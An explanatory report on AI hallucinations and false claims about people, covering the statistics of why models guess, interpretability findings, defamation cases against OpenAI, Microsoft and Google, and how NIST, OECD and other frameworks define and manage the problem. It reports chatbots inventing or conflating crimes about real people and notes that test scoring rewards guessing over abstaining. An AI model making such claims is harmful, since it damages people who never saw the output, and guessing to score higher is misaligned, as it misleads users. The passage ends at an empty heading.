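# Hallucinated and Inappropriate AI Outputs: How Institutions Define Them and Handle False Claims About People

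## What hallucinated and inappropriate outputs are and how they arise

Some of the text that generative AI systems write is false. In 2023, a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about a lawsuit. The chatbot wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, of defrauding and embezzling funds from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Walters had no part in the suit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters sued OpenAI that June and lost in May 2025.

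Researchers and companies usually use "hallucination" for output that an AI system presents as fact but that is untrue or supported by neither real-world data nor the sources the system was given. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers "confabulation". Three other kinds of bad output look much the same to a reader but have different causes.

Inappropriate output is unfit for its setting because it is offensive, demeaning, intrusive or unsafe. It can still be true, as when a chatbot tells a stranger a private person's real medical history. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product teams, lists "inaccurate" output (wrong, fabricated or ungrounded) separately from "inappropriate or unsafe" output, which includes content that targets individuals. The feedback form that the guide recommends also has separate options for output that "wasn't factual" and for "unsafe or problematic content".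 An invented embezzlement charge is inaccurate, and arguably unsafe too.

In deliberate disinformation, a person wants to spread a falsehood and may well use a chatbot to write it, whereas nobody involved in Riehl's query wanted a story about Walters. A system can also repeat a mistake that a newspaper or website made earlier, which computer scientists call "garbage in, garbage out". The page containing that mistake can be corrected, but an invented claim has no source page to correct. Often the only way to tell a repeated mistake from an invented claim is to check the sources.

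Walters sued for defamation, a false statement of fact that is communicated to someone other than its subject and injures the subject's reputation. The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove varies by country.

### Where the training text runs out

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. For Einstein's birthday, one date is much more probable than any other because the training text repeats it many times. A local radio host may appear on only a handful of pages. But the training text also contains millions of sentences about other people that give dates, employers and occasionally criminal charges, so the model can produce a well-formed sentence about the host whether or not it has learned the facts.

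*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on facts about its lead author, Adam Kalai. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year. The models were not searching the web.

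Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation that does not depend on models writing one word at a time. They start with a task that is easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort them by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that the error rate in a base model's own writing is at least twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections that are small in cases like birthdays. Misspelled words are easy to sort, so models rarely produce them. But a wrong birthday looks just like a right one, so a model has no way to sort birthdays that were missing from its training text, and it will also write wrong ones.

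The size of the effect depends on what they call the singleton rate. Take N training examples, each pairing a question about somebody with a response. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once among them with a real answer (examples where the response is "I don't know" do not count), and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. The idea builds on an estimator of Alan Turing's: the share of items that turn up exactly once in a sample is a good guess at the chance that the next item will be one the sample never contained. With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem then gives

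err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where err is the share of the base model's responses that are wrong and |E| is the number of wrong answers available (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model puts on responses above the sorting threshold and the share of real text that falls there. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could reduce its training loss simply by rescaling those probabilities.

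Suppose, then, that a fifth of the training examples about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The paper's rule of thumb is that the base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Putting numbers into the formula gives something a little weaker. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/|E| takes off about half a percentage point. The term in N takes off far more unless the training set is large, as the following values show for a singleton rate of 20% and δ of zero:

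| Training examples about birthdays (N) | Subtracted for sample size | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The 20% is what the bound approaches for very large collections of facts, not a measurement of any actual model. The bound cannot be improved much, however, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method achieves an error rate no higher than the singleton rate plus a small allowance for sample size.

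The theorem's assumptions fit birthdays better than accusations. It assumes that each correct answer is a random pick from equally likely options, is unrelated to the answers for other people, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that questions come up in the same proportions as in that text. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination where the text contains mistakes or a fact can be stated in several ways. But a criminal record is not a random pick from equally likely options, since most people have none. "Has this man faced a fraud charge?" also has only one wrong answer, and with |E| equal to 1 the formula subtracts 2, leaving nothing above zero (the paper treats true-or-false questions under separate theorems). "What did the lawsuit accuse him of?" has many wrong answers and is closer to the birthday case. For false accusations,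 then, the theorem seems to explain the mechanism well but provide no usable rate.

An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) revisits that version and separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that it does so at a particular rate, roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training text. One form of the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and removing that dependence requires a further assumption about probabilities.

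The bound applies to calibrated base models, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A system can avoid it by abstaining, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program with a calculator and a database of fixed questions that returns "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The bound also doesn't cover systems with web search. The theorem assumes that the model's only information comes from the N training examples, so it gives no error rate for an assistant that can look up the missing birthday on a page. But search may not help when the model miscounts or contradicts the user's prompt, and when it finds nothing, as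 sometimes happens, the model must still guess or abstain.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further, often to make it more truthful. This post-training removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to how models are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores are tuning it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring.

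They propose stating a confidence target in each test question. If the instructions say to answer only when at least 90% confident, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same blind guess at a birthday would lose about nine points on average. They want this rule in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others.

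The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but this is an argument about incentives, supported by a short survey of benchmarks. The paper does not train the same model under both scoring rules to measure the difference. Models do vary widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names each and explicitly allowed the response "NA". The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, and gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the larger gpt-5. The test covered microbes rather than people, and a wholly invented name is probably an easier case than a half-familiar one. Still, the wide range suggests that abstention depends heavily on how developers build and train a model.

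### Familiar names with nothing behind them

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, fired almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

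They then manually boosted these features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma refuse almost every time, and even caused a refusal to answer a question about a well-known player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent athlete, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

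Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, a circuit causes the model to reply that it lacks the information, and a "known entity" feature switches that circuit off when the name is familiar. The model declined to answer when given the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, it stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

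The same misfire also happens without any intervention. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model has no other information about the person, and the model then produces a plausible answer. If this holds for other models, the people most at risk may be those whose names recur in text with little biography attached, such as reporters who appear mainly in bylines, rather than celebrities or complete unknowns. This is an inference, since neither group of researchers studied accusations.

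The evidence also comes from small models that their makers have since replaced, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. Researchers have since moved from studying whether a model will hallucinate to studying what kind of mistake it will make. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses the same type of feature to detect hallucinations and links individual features to distinct errors, such as giving a wrong number or replacing one entity with another.

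### Two people in one biography

Replacing one entity with another is a particular danger for people who share a name. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who lives in Maryland. Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the September 11 attacks. According to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, the veteran searched for his own name on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and got a short text that combined the two men's biographies and attributed to him an eighteen-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, the text linked to the other man's Wikipedia page and was labeled as generated by AI from "multiple online sources".

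Battle, acting without a lawyer, sued Microsoft in July 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration because the terms of the Microsoft account Battle had held since 2003 required it. The court put the lawsuit on hold without deciding whether the summary was defamatory. Haynes Boone later found nothing on the docket to show whether the arbitration had finished.

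The prison sentence was real, but it belonged to someone else. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deliberately reproduces this kind of error. The researchers randomly selected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list entries that share a name. Each name had 4.6 entries on average. When prompted to write biographies, models combined true claims about several namesakes into one false biography. Someone who checks such a text sentence by sentence can find a good source for every sentence and still miss the error.

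Retrieval does not remove this problem and can also cause it. A system with retrieval turns the user's question into a search, fetches some pages, and passes extracts to the model, which writes its answer from them. The search may return a page about a namesake, which is apparently what happened to Battle. The model may also combine extracts about different subjects. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that a Munich court found this kind of error in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The court found that the summaries had tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with disreputable firms, and had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained. That case involved companies, but the same error can happen with people.

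A model can also make a false claim when it cites a single, accurate page. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked as a prison informant for the FBI against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, a story that later became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 a Google AI Overview described him as serving life without parole for murdering three women. The summary cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such statement, according to the court opinion in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The passages that Reason reprints do not explain the error, but the model may have confused Keene with Hall, who figures in the same story. Keene's allegations are still unproven. A judge let most of his case go forward in September 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports an amended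 complaint on October 14 alleging further false statements.

In April 2023, Fortune reported a similar reversal, in which ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery in a case where he had been the whistleblower. Each man was connected to a crime because he had helped expose it. A model would make mistakes like these if it picked up which names appear near which crimes but was less reliable about who did what. Neither account includes evidence from inside the systems that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

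## How policy frameworks define the category and ask organisations to manage it

An organisation that runs a chatbot usually cannot tell whether a false statement came from a missing fact, two people sharing a name, or confusion about a person's role. Most policy frameworks define the problem by what the system writes, whatever the cause. They ask organisations to manage it like other technical risks, by testing the system, checking its output and telling users about its limits. Nearly all the definitions cover an invented crime, but they differ on whether to include guesses that turn out to be true, errors copied from a source and statements that the system hedges.

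*What are Hallucinations (in AI)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a version of the common definition of hallucinations as untrue output that real-world data does not support. It covers incorrect, misleading or fabricated information "presented as factual", and adds that this often happens when neither the training data nor real-world facts support the output.

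The formula contains two conditions, and how they relate depends on what "real-world data" means. If it means the facts themselves, every untrue statement is also unsupported, so the second condition adds nothing. If it means the documents available to the system (its training text and any pages it retrieved), a statement can be false but supported, because the page was wrong, or true but unsupported, because the model guessed correctly. In that case, joining the conditions with "and" covers only statements that are both false and unsupported, while "or" also covers statements that are just one of the two.

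### Two definitions in one document

The US standards institute, NIST, gives the fullest definition. Its guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), describes twelve risks, from help with chemical weapons to energy use. The second is confabulation, which is "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users.

Two pages later, a longer definition does not mention misleading the user. It also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context, even if the output is true. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a letter and the summary includes a true detail that is not in the letter, the summary is a confabulation under the longer definition but not under the short one.

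Neither wording mentions whether a source supports the statement, so a false statement counts whether the model invented it or found it on a web page. It also counts if nobody believes it, because the short definition covers content by which users *may* be misled. The embezzlement story about Mark Walters would therefore qualify, even though Fred Riehl soon found that it was false.

The word "confidently" could exclude some false and damaging statements from the category. A chatbot might write that it isn't sure but thinks a man was once convicted of fraud, when he wasn't. That statement is hardly confident, so on a plain reading it falls outside the category. NIST attributes the danger largely to the confident tone, which leads users to act on false content or pass it on, and gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis from a faulty summary of a patient's records. This reasoning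 works less well for rumours about people, which can do harm even when the teller sounds unsure.

According to a footnote, some commenters told NIST that the more familiar terms "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to something that is not human, which NIST treats as a risk in its own right. "Confabulation" only partly solves this, because it is also a clinical term for false memories that a patient sincerely reports, and the definition still describes software as confident. But it avoids wrongly suggesting that a language model perceives something that is not there when it invents a criminal conviction.

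### Shorter definitions elsewhere

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a simpler test. Its *Risks and Unknowns* defines a hallucination as an "incorrect yet convincing" output from a text-generating model. "Convincing" describes the output's likely effect on a reader rather than its tone, so a hedged accusation could still count. The OECD also calls hallucination unintentional and says it can happen when the training data lacks the correct answer, though an output can qualify without that cause.

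The New Zealand government's *Misinformation, hallucinations and GenAI*, which advises public agencies, adopts the OECD wording. It separates hallucination from deliberate disinformation and from misinformation, which is false or misleading information that nobody created or shared with the direct intention of causing harm. The boundary with misinformation is hard to maintain. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction and an official pastes it into a briefing in good faith, the hallucination also seems to meet the government's definition of misinformation. NIST accepts this overlap and describes confabulations as a source of misinformation.

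The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, approaches the subject through freedom of expression. Its media committee adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. A March 2026 version, the *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression*, attributes hallucination to the prediction of probable words, which often conflicts with facts. It adds that systems routinely produce false answers or cite sources that do not exist. Its description of hallucination does not depend on the output's tone or on whether a reader is misled.

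The main victims in the note are readers, who have a right to reliable information, and the public, which may stop trusting what it reads. The Council of Europe does recognise damage to reputation when a system misattributes its sources and harms the original authors. It also warns about people misusing the technology to attack journalists, human rights defenders and politicians with false information. An unprompted false accusation against a private person fits neither passage well.

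IBM publishes a "risk atlas" for companies that build on AI models. Its entry *Hallucination risk for AI* (2025) uses a different standard, covering content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". The entry also calls this problem lack of groundedness. The standard is useful to engineers because they can compare an answer with a document more easily than with the world. However, an answer that matches the document will repeat any mistakes in it.

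The Government of Singapore's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) lists hallucination, along with copyright infringement, among the risks that generative AI has introduced, but does not define the term there. The draft is more useful on who should act when something goes wrong.

### Four statements about a vet

The differences are easier to see with an example. Elin Marsh is a fictional vet with no criminal record and a valid licence. A user asks a chatbot for a short profile of her, and the answer might include any of these statements:

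- Marsh has a 2016 conviction for insurance fraud. She has no such conviction, and no document available to the system mentions one.
- Marsh's birthday is 9 March. The model had no information about it and guessed correctly.
- Marsh lost her licence in 2019. A local news site once published this by mistake, and the chatbot repeats it accurately with a link.
- Marsh failed her licensing exam twice, which suggests that she is not very bright. The exam results are true and on the public record.

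The first is false and unsupported, the second is true but unsupported, and the third is false but supported. What the fourth says about the exam results is true and supported, but it adds an insult. In the table, "real-world data" in both versions of the common formula means the documents available to the system.

| Definition | Invented conviction | Lucky birthday | Copied error | Demeaning remark |
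|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common formula with "and" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Common formula with "or" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| NIST, short | Covered if stated confidently | Not covered | Covered if stated confidently | Not covered |
| NIST, longer | Covered if stated confidently | Covered only if it departs from the prompt | Covered if stated confidently | Not covered |
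| OECD and New Zealand government | Covered if convincing | Not covered | Covered if convincing | Not covered |
| Council of Europe | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| IBM | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |

Some of these entries depend on interpretation. The birthday answer would depart from the prompt if the user had told the chatbot to answer only when it knew, as Kalai and colleagues did in their test. In IBM's case, nothing in the system's data supports the guess, though it is not inaccurate. The Council of Europe refers to false answers that a system produces "by statistically generating content", which fits invented answers better than copied ones.

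The copied error about a lost licence may harm Marsh as much as the invented conviction, and the link makes it look more credible. Only the copied error has a source page to correct, and the organisation needs a different test for each error. Checking each answer against its source will flag the conviction but miss the lost licence, which a comparison with the licensing board's register would catch.

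The model's lucky guess at Marsh's birthday does Marsh no harm, and it is reasonable to leave it out of a list of false claims. But a company that wants to know how its system behaves should still count it, because the same model will guess other people's birthdays.

### What "inappropriate" adds

No definition of hallucination covers the remark about the exam, because its facts are true, so organisations need another category for it. NIST uses "inappropriate" in several of its suggested actions, including one on filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Listing "false" separately suggests that something can be inappropriate without being false, although the list gives no criteria for distinguishing the two.

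Two of the institute's other risks come closer. "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" includes disparaging and stereotyping material, and "Data Privacy" includes leaks of sensitive information and correct guesses about it. However, an insult to one vet is probably not hate speech, and a public exam result is not a leak. The OECD gives "misleading or inappropriate content" as an example of biased output. The insult would fit if it reflected a stereotype, for instance about women in the profession, but less clearly if it was merely rude.

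Whether an output is inappropriate depends on its setting, so fact-checking alone can't settle it. The same exam results might be relevant to a licensing board but gratuitous in a profile for pet owners. NIST suggests that organisations work with experts in a setting to identify its social norms and expectations, and that human moderators review output where appropriate. These tasks differ from verifying citations, and a team that is good at one may have no skill in the other.

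Under AI 600-1, an invented criminal conviction can be both a confabulation and a privacy risk. The privacy section acknowledges that a wrong inference can harm the person it concerns, gives confabulations as an example, and counts criminal convictions as sensitive information. This is the document's clearest recognition of false claims about people, but it appears under privacy rather than confabulation. Defamation is not one of the document's twelve risks, though it has its own category in AILuminate, a safety benchmark for AI models.

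### The case for managing errors as a reliability risk

The frameworks all assume that generative systems will sometimes be wrong and that organisations should make the errors rarer and less harmful. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of how the models work. In one possible grouping of its twelve risks, it places confabulation with malfunctions rather than misuse. It also links confabulation to qualities such as safety and reliability, but not to accountability or privacy.

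In this framework, risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, and an organisation can reduce both. It can make false statements less likely by choosing a better model, connecting it to reliable documents or having it decline to answer more often. It can limit the damage by not using the system for decisions about people, or by having an employee check each answer before it is used.

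Perhaps the best argument for this approach is that it can protect people who never find out about a false claim. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that an applicant has a conviction, and the landlord chooses someone else. The applicant can't sue or complain about something she has never heard of. A test that finds the fault before release protects her and anyone else the system would have made the same kind of error about. Lawsuits are also slow and uncertain. Walters waited nearly two years and lost, and Jeffery Battle's claim went to arbitration.

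Organisations can also adjust their precautions to how a system is used. Invented content is welcome in a short story, and NIST notes that it can be desirable in images, audio and video, but it is dangerous in a patient's medical summary. The organisation deploying a system generally knows how it will be used, and can set stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm.

China's framework applies the same idea to whole classes of system. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China, the new version grades AI risks at five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where an application is used, how capable it is and how widely it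 operates. On that logic, a false sentence about Marsh calls for more care in a national search engine than in one clinic's internal tool.

New Zealand's advice is the most practical for an individual office. Officials can instruct the model to answer "I do not know" when it is unsure. They should check that its references are legitimate and suitable, compare its claims with credible sources and experts, and tell their manager that they used the tool. They should publish nothing until somebody has verified and approved it. An official who checked the references would probably catch the invented conviction, because it has no genuine reference. The lost licence would pass that check because the news report exists, so an official would catch it only by comparing it with another source.

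The Government of Singapore's draft proposes giving each company responsibility according to how much control it has, so that whoever is able to protect users does so. The government takes the idea from cloud computing, where the company that runs the servers and the customer that builds on them agree in advance who secures what. Developers and deployers would also disclose their safety measures, test results and known risks in a standard form, which the government compares to food labels. It also describes retrieval as a common way to reduce hallucinations.

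### The eighteen actions on confabulation

AI 600-1 turns this approach into 212 suggested actions. Each has an identifier and one or more labels for the risks it addresses, and eighteen have the label "Confabulation". The identifiers group the actions under governing (GV), mapping (MP), measuring (MS) and managing (MG). None of the eighteen is in the mapping group, which deals with the purpose, setting and likely effects of a system.

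| Action | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum performance thresholds and review them before approving a release |
| GV-4.1-001 | Keep improving how it measures risk, and document the system with techniques that help explain its output |
| GV-5.1-002 | Explain interactions with the system to users beforehand, especially where the risks are greater |
| MS-2.3-001 | Consider benchmark results when choosing a model to adapt or connect to retrieval |
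| MS-2.3-002 | Use empirically validated methods to evaluate claims about what a model can do |
| MS-2.3-004 | Test in a purpose-built environment, such as the institute's own Dioptra software |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests |
| MS-2.5-003 | Verify the sources and citations in outputs, both before release and afterwards |
| MS-2.6-005 | Make sure that the system can monitor its output and repair errors when the organisation detects security anomalies, threats or impacts |
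| MS-2.9-001 | Apply explanation techniques, such as changing a prompt to see what changes in the answer, and document the results |
| MS-2.13-001 | Show that each metric measures what it is supposed to measure, and estimate its bias and variance |
| MS-3.2-001 | Set up ways to identify emerging risks, including by consulting outsiders |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios |
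| MG-2.2-009 | Consider using synthetic data and other privacy techniques responsibly in development |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire models that perform outside the organisation's limits |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system after release, and evaluate whether the monitoring works |
| MG-4.1-004 | Use active learning, in which a system singles out informative cases, to find failures and unexpected outputs |
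| MG-4.3-002 | Record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts |

Most of these are sensible precautions for any software that makes mistakes. The warning about narrow tests is particularly useful, because a model can do well on general knowledge and still invent things about obscure people. But the list mostly concerns the quality of testing and monitoring. Only MS-2.5-003 involves checking the sources behind an answer. MG-4.3-002 calls for the organisation to record a reported error, but does not call for it to correct the error or reply to the person who reported it.

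A compliance team that searched for the label "Confabulation" would also miss five of the most relevant actions. Two of them, comparing output with known facts (MP-2.3-001) and fact-checking it (MP-2.3-003), have only the label "Information Integrity". The other three are the filter against false content (MG-3.2-005) and the two actions that mention recourse (GV-3.2-004 and GV-5.1-001).

This may be because the public working group behind the document concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). Many actions therefore deal with the origin of content rather than its truth. NIST also warns that current testing methods often rely on laboratory conditions that may not carry over to actual use, and that the wider impact of confabulations is difficult to estimate.

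### What the subject can ask for

None of this gives Elin Marsh a remedy, because a company that ignored both the NIST and Council of Europe texts would owe her nothing for doing so. The web page for the parent framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as intended for voluntary use. The Council of Europe's *Public consultation on the draft guidance note* describes the note as non-binding, and the governments' representatives "took note" of it, according to *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026).

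China has moved further from guidance towards formal standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national safety standard for generative AI services, took effect that November. In a note with the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggests that the second version of the governance framework may also become a foundation for later policy. The framework's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei.

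Under AI 600-1, each organisation chooses how much risk to tolerate, and the document sets no acceptable rate of false statements. If a company accepts one false statement per thousand answers about people, a system that gives ten million such answers a month can make ten thousand false statements and stay within the limit. The company gains from releasing the product, while much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the limit. A careful company would count their losses when judging how severe the risk is, but nothing obliges it to.

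The guidance mostly protects users. The short definition describes confabulation as a danger to users, Singapore's draft aims to make companies responsible to "end-users", and IBM's entry describes harm to "owners and users" of models. IBM's example is a lawyer who filed a brief with invented cases after ChatGPT responded that they were real, and the court sanctioned the lawyers. He could have checked the cases, but Marsh can't check what a model says about her because it appears in someone else's conversation.

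Defenders of the approach can reply that risk guidance, like a fire code, is meant to prevent harm, and that other law decides who pays compensation afterwards. Subjects of false claims may be able to sue for defamation, and European data protection authorities treat the accuracy of personal data as a legal duty. The guidance might even help a claimant show in court what a careful company would have done. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the subjects of false claims dependent on whether the other law works.

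The guidance in AI 600-1 offers little to the people whom AI outputs describe, though it could include them with modest effort. Its MEASURE 3.3 heading calls for ways for users and "impacted communities" to report problems and appeal outcomes. The five actions below it cover effects on social groups, how users perceive content, stereotypes, training materials and feedback on provenance, but none sets up a way to appeal. Elsewhere the document mentions requests for rectification, but only as something to monitor when tracking changes to a dataset.

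The Council of Europe recommends remedies for people whose freedom of expression an AI system has unduly restricted. These include a regulator's power to suspend a product, access to evidence about how a system operates, and the ability to stop using the product. The last remedy doesn't help people who never used the product. The Council's note leaves the right to privacy outside its scope, and the European Court of Human Rights generally treats protection of reputation as part of that right.

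New Zealand's guidance comes closer. Agencies should make clear that they used generative AI and that people can challenge the result. "People" presumably includes the person described, so Marsh could object if an agency published the false claim of a conviction. But the guidance sets no deadline or procedure for challenges, and it does not apply to private companies.

NIST could add a similar channel. It is revising the parent framework and expects to include further actions in future versions of AI 600-1. As of mid-2026, however, the July 2024 version was still its listed profile for generative AI, and the new profile it proposed in April 2026 was for critical infrastructure.

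Of the proposals in Singapore's draft, no-fault insurance would help Marsh most, if it were extended to people like him. The Government of Singapore expects that some harms will slip through any division of responsibility, and suggests considering such insurance as a safety net. An injured person could then receive payment without proving that a company had been careless, which is often hard when the cause lies inside a model. But the draft discusses insurance as protection for end-users. To cover Marsh, a scheme would also have to include people whom a system describes, and set a payment for the harm done by a false report of a conviction that perhaps one landlord read. The draft also encourages reporting channels for safety flaws, modelled on those in software security, where a company typically has 90 days to fix a problem before it becomes public, a long time for a false report of a conviction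 to remain in circulation.

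## Why false claims about people are treated as a separate harm

The main argument for treating false claims about people separately from other hallucinations is that the person described is usually not the user. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly calls a fraudster usually did not ask the question or accept the terms of service, and may never have a chance to see the answer and check it.

Jeffery Battle was an exception because he had searched for his own name and accepted Microsoft's terms. Someone without an account has not accepted such terms, but also has not seen the provider's warnings.

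A false accusation can damage someone's reputation as soon as a reader believes it, even if the reader does nothing, whereas a faulty medical summary does harm through what the doctor relying on it does next. If the reader does act on the accusation, for example by hiring somebody else, the accused person bears the loss and the reader may never discover the mistake. Users therefore have little reason to check claims about other people, and providers may hear about few of the errors. Whether the reader believes the claim does matter, though. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the Georgia court that ruled against Mark Walters found that Fred Riehl had not believed ChatGPT's story.

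Some of the damage from false claims is to a person's dignity, which is hard to value in money and can be hurt even if the person loses no work. Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, sued Microsoft and an Indian news outlet after an AI-generated article, published with his photograph, falsely stated that he faced trial for sexual misconduct. He called the experience "traumatizing", PPC Land reports. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his country's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons.

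### Lost contracts in Minnesota

The most detailed account of lost work comes from Wolf River Electric, a company that installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its employees found a Google summary stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the company's *Summons* (2025), which contains its complaint against Google, the attorney general has never sued Wolf River Electric.

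The summary cited four pages. Two, a press release from the attorney general and a local news report, covered a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies and did not mention Wolf River. The other two were a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees, and Wolf River alleges that neither mentioned the attorney general suing it. Other searches produced different versions of the story. One dated the suit to March 2024, and another implied that Wolf River was among the companies whose settlements had returned over $300,000 to consumers.

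Wolf River Electric lists four pieces of business it lost within nine days in March 2025. A customer ended a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits he had found on Google. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing the company. A third ended a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured him the claims were false. A non-profit dropped two projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year".

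The four itemised losses add up to about $390,000, but the company is asking for far more. In a letter served with the complaint, it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 it was estimating damages of $110 million to $210 million. None of the itemised losses falls in 2024, and contract prices don't show how much profit the company lost. These losses are better evidence of how a false claim can make a company lose business than of how much business this company lost.

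The false claim about a government lawsuit also spread beyond Google. A Reddit user repeated it as fact, and Wolf River alleges that competitors did too. Some of the AI-written answers told readers how to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did. Google told reporters that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But a search in November 2025 still returned the false claim, according to PPC Land.

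These allegations have not yet gone to trial. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The ruling did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

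### What AILuminate counts as defamation

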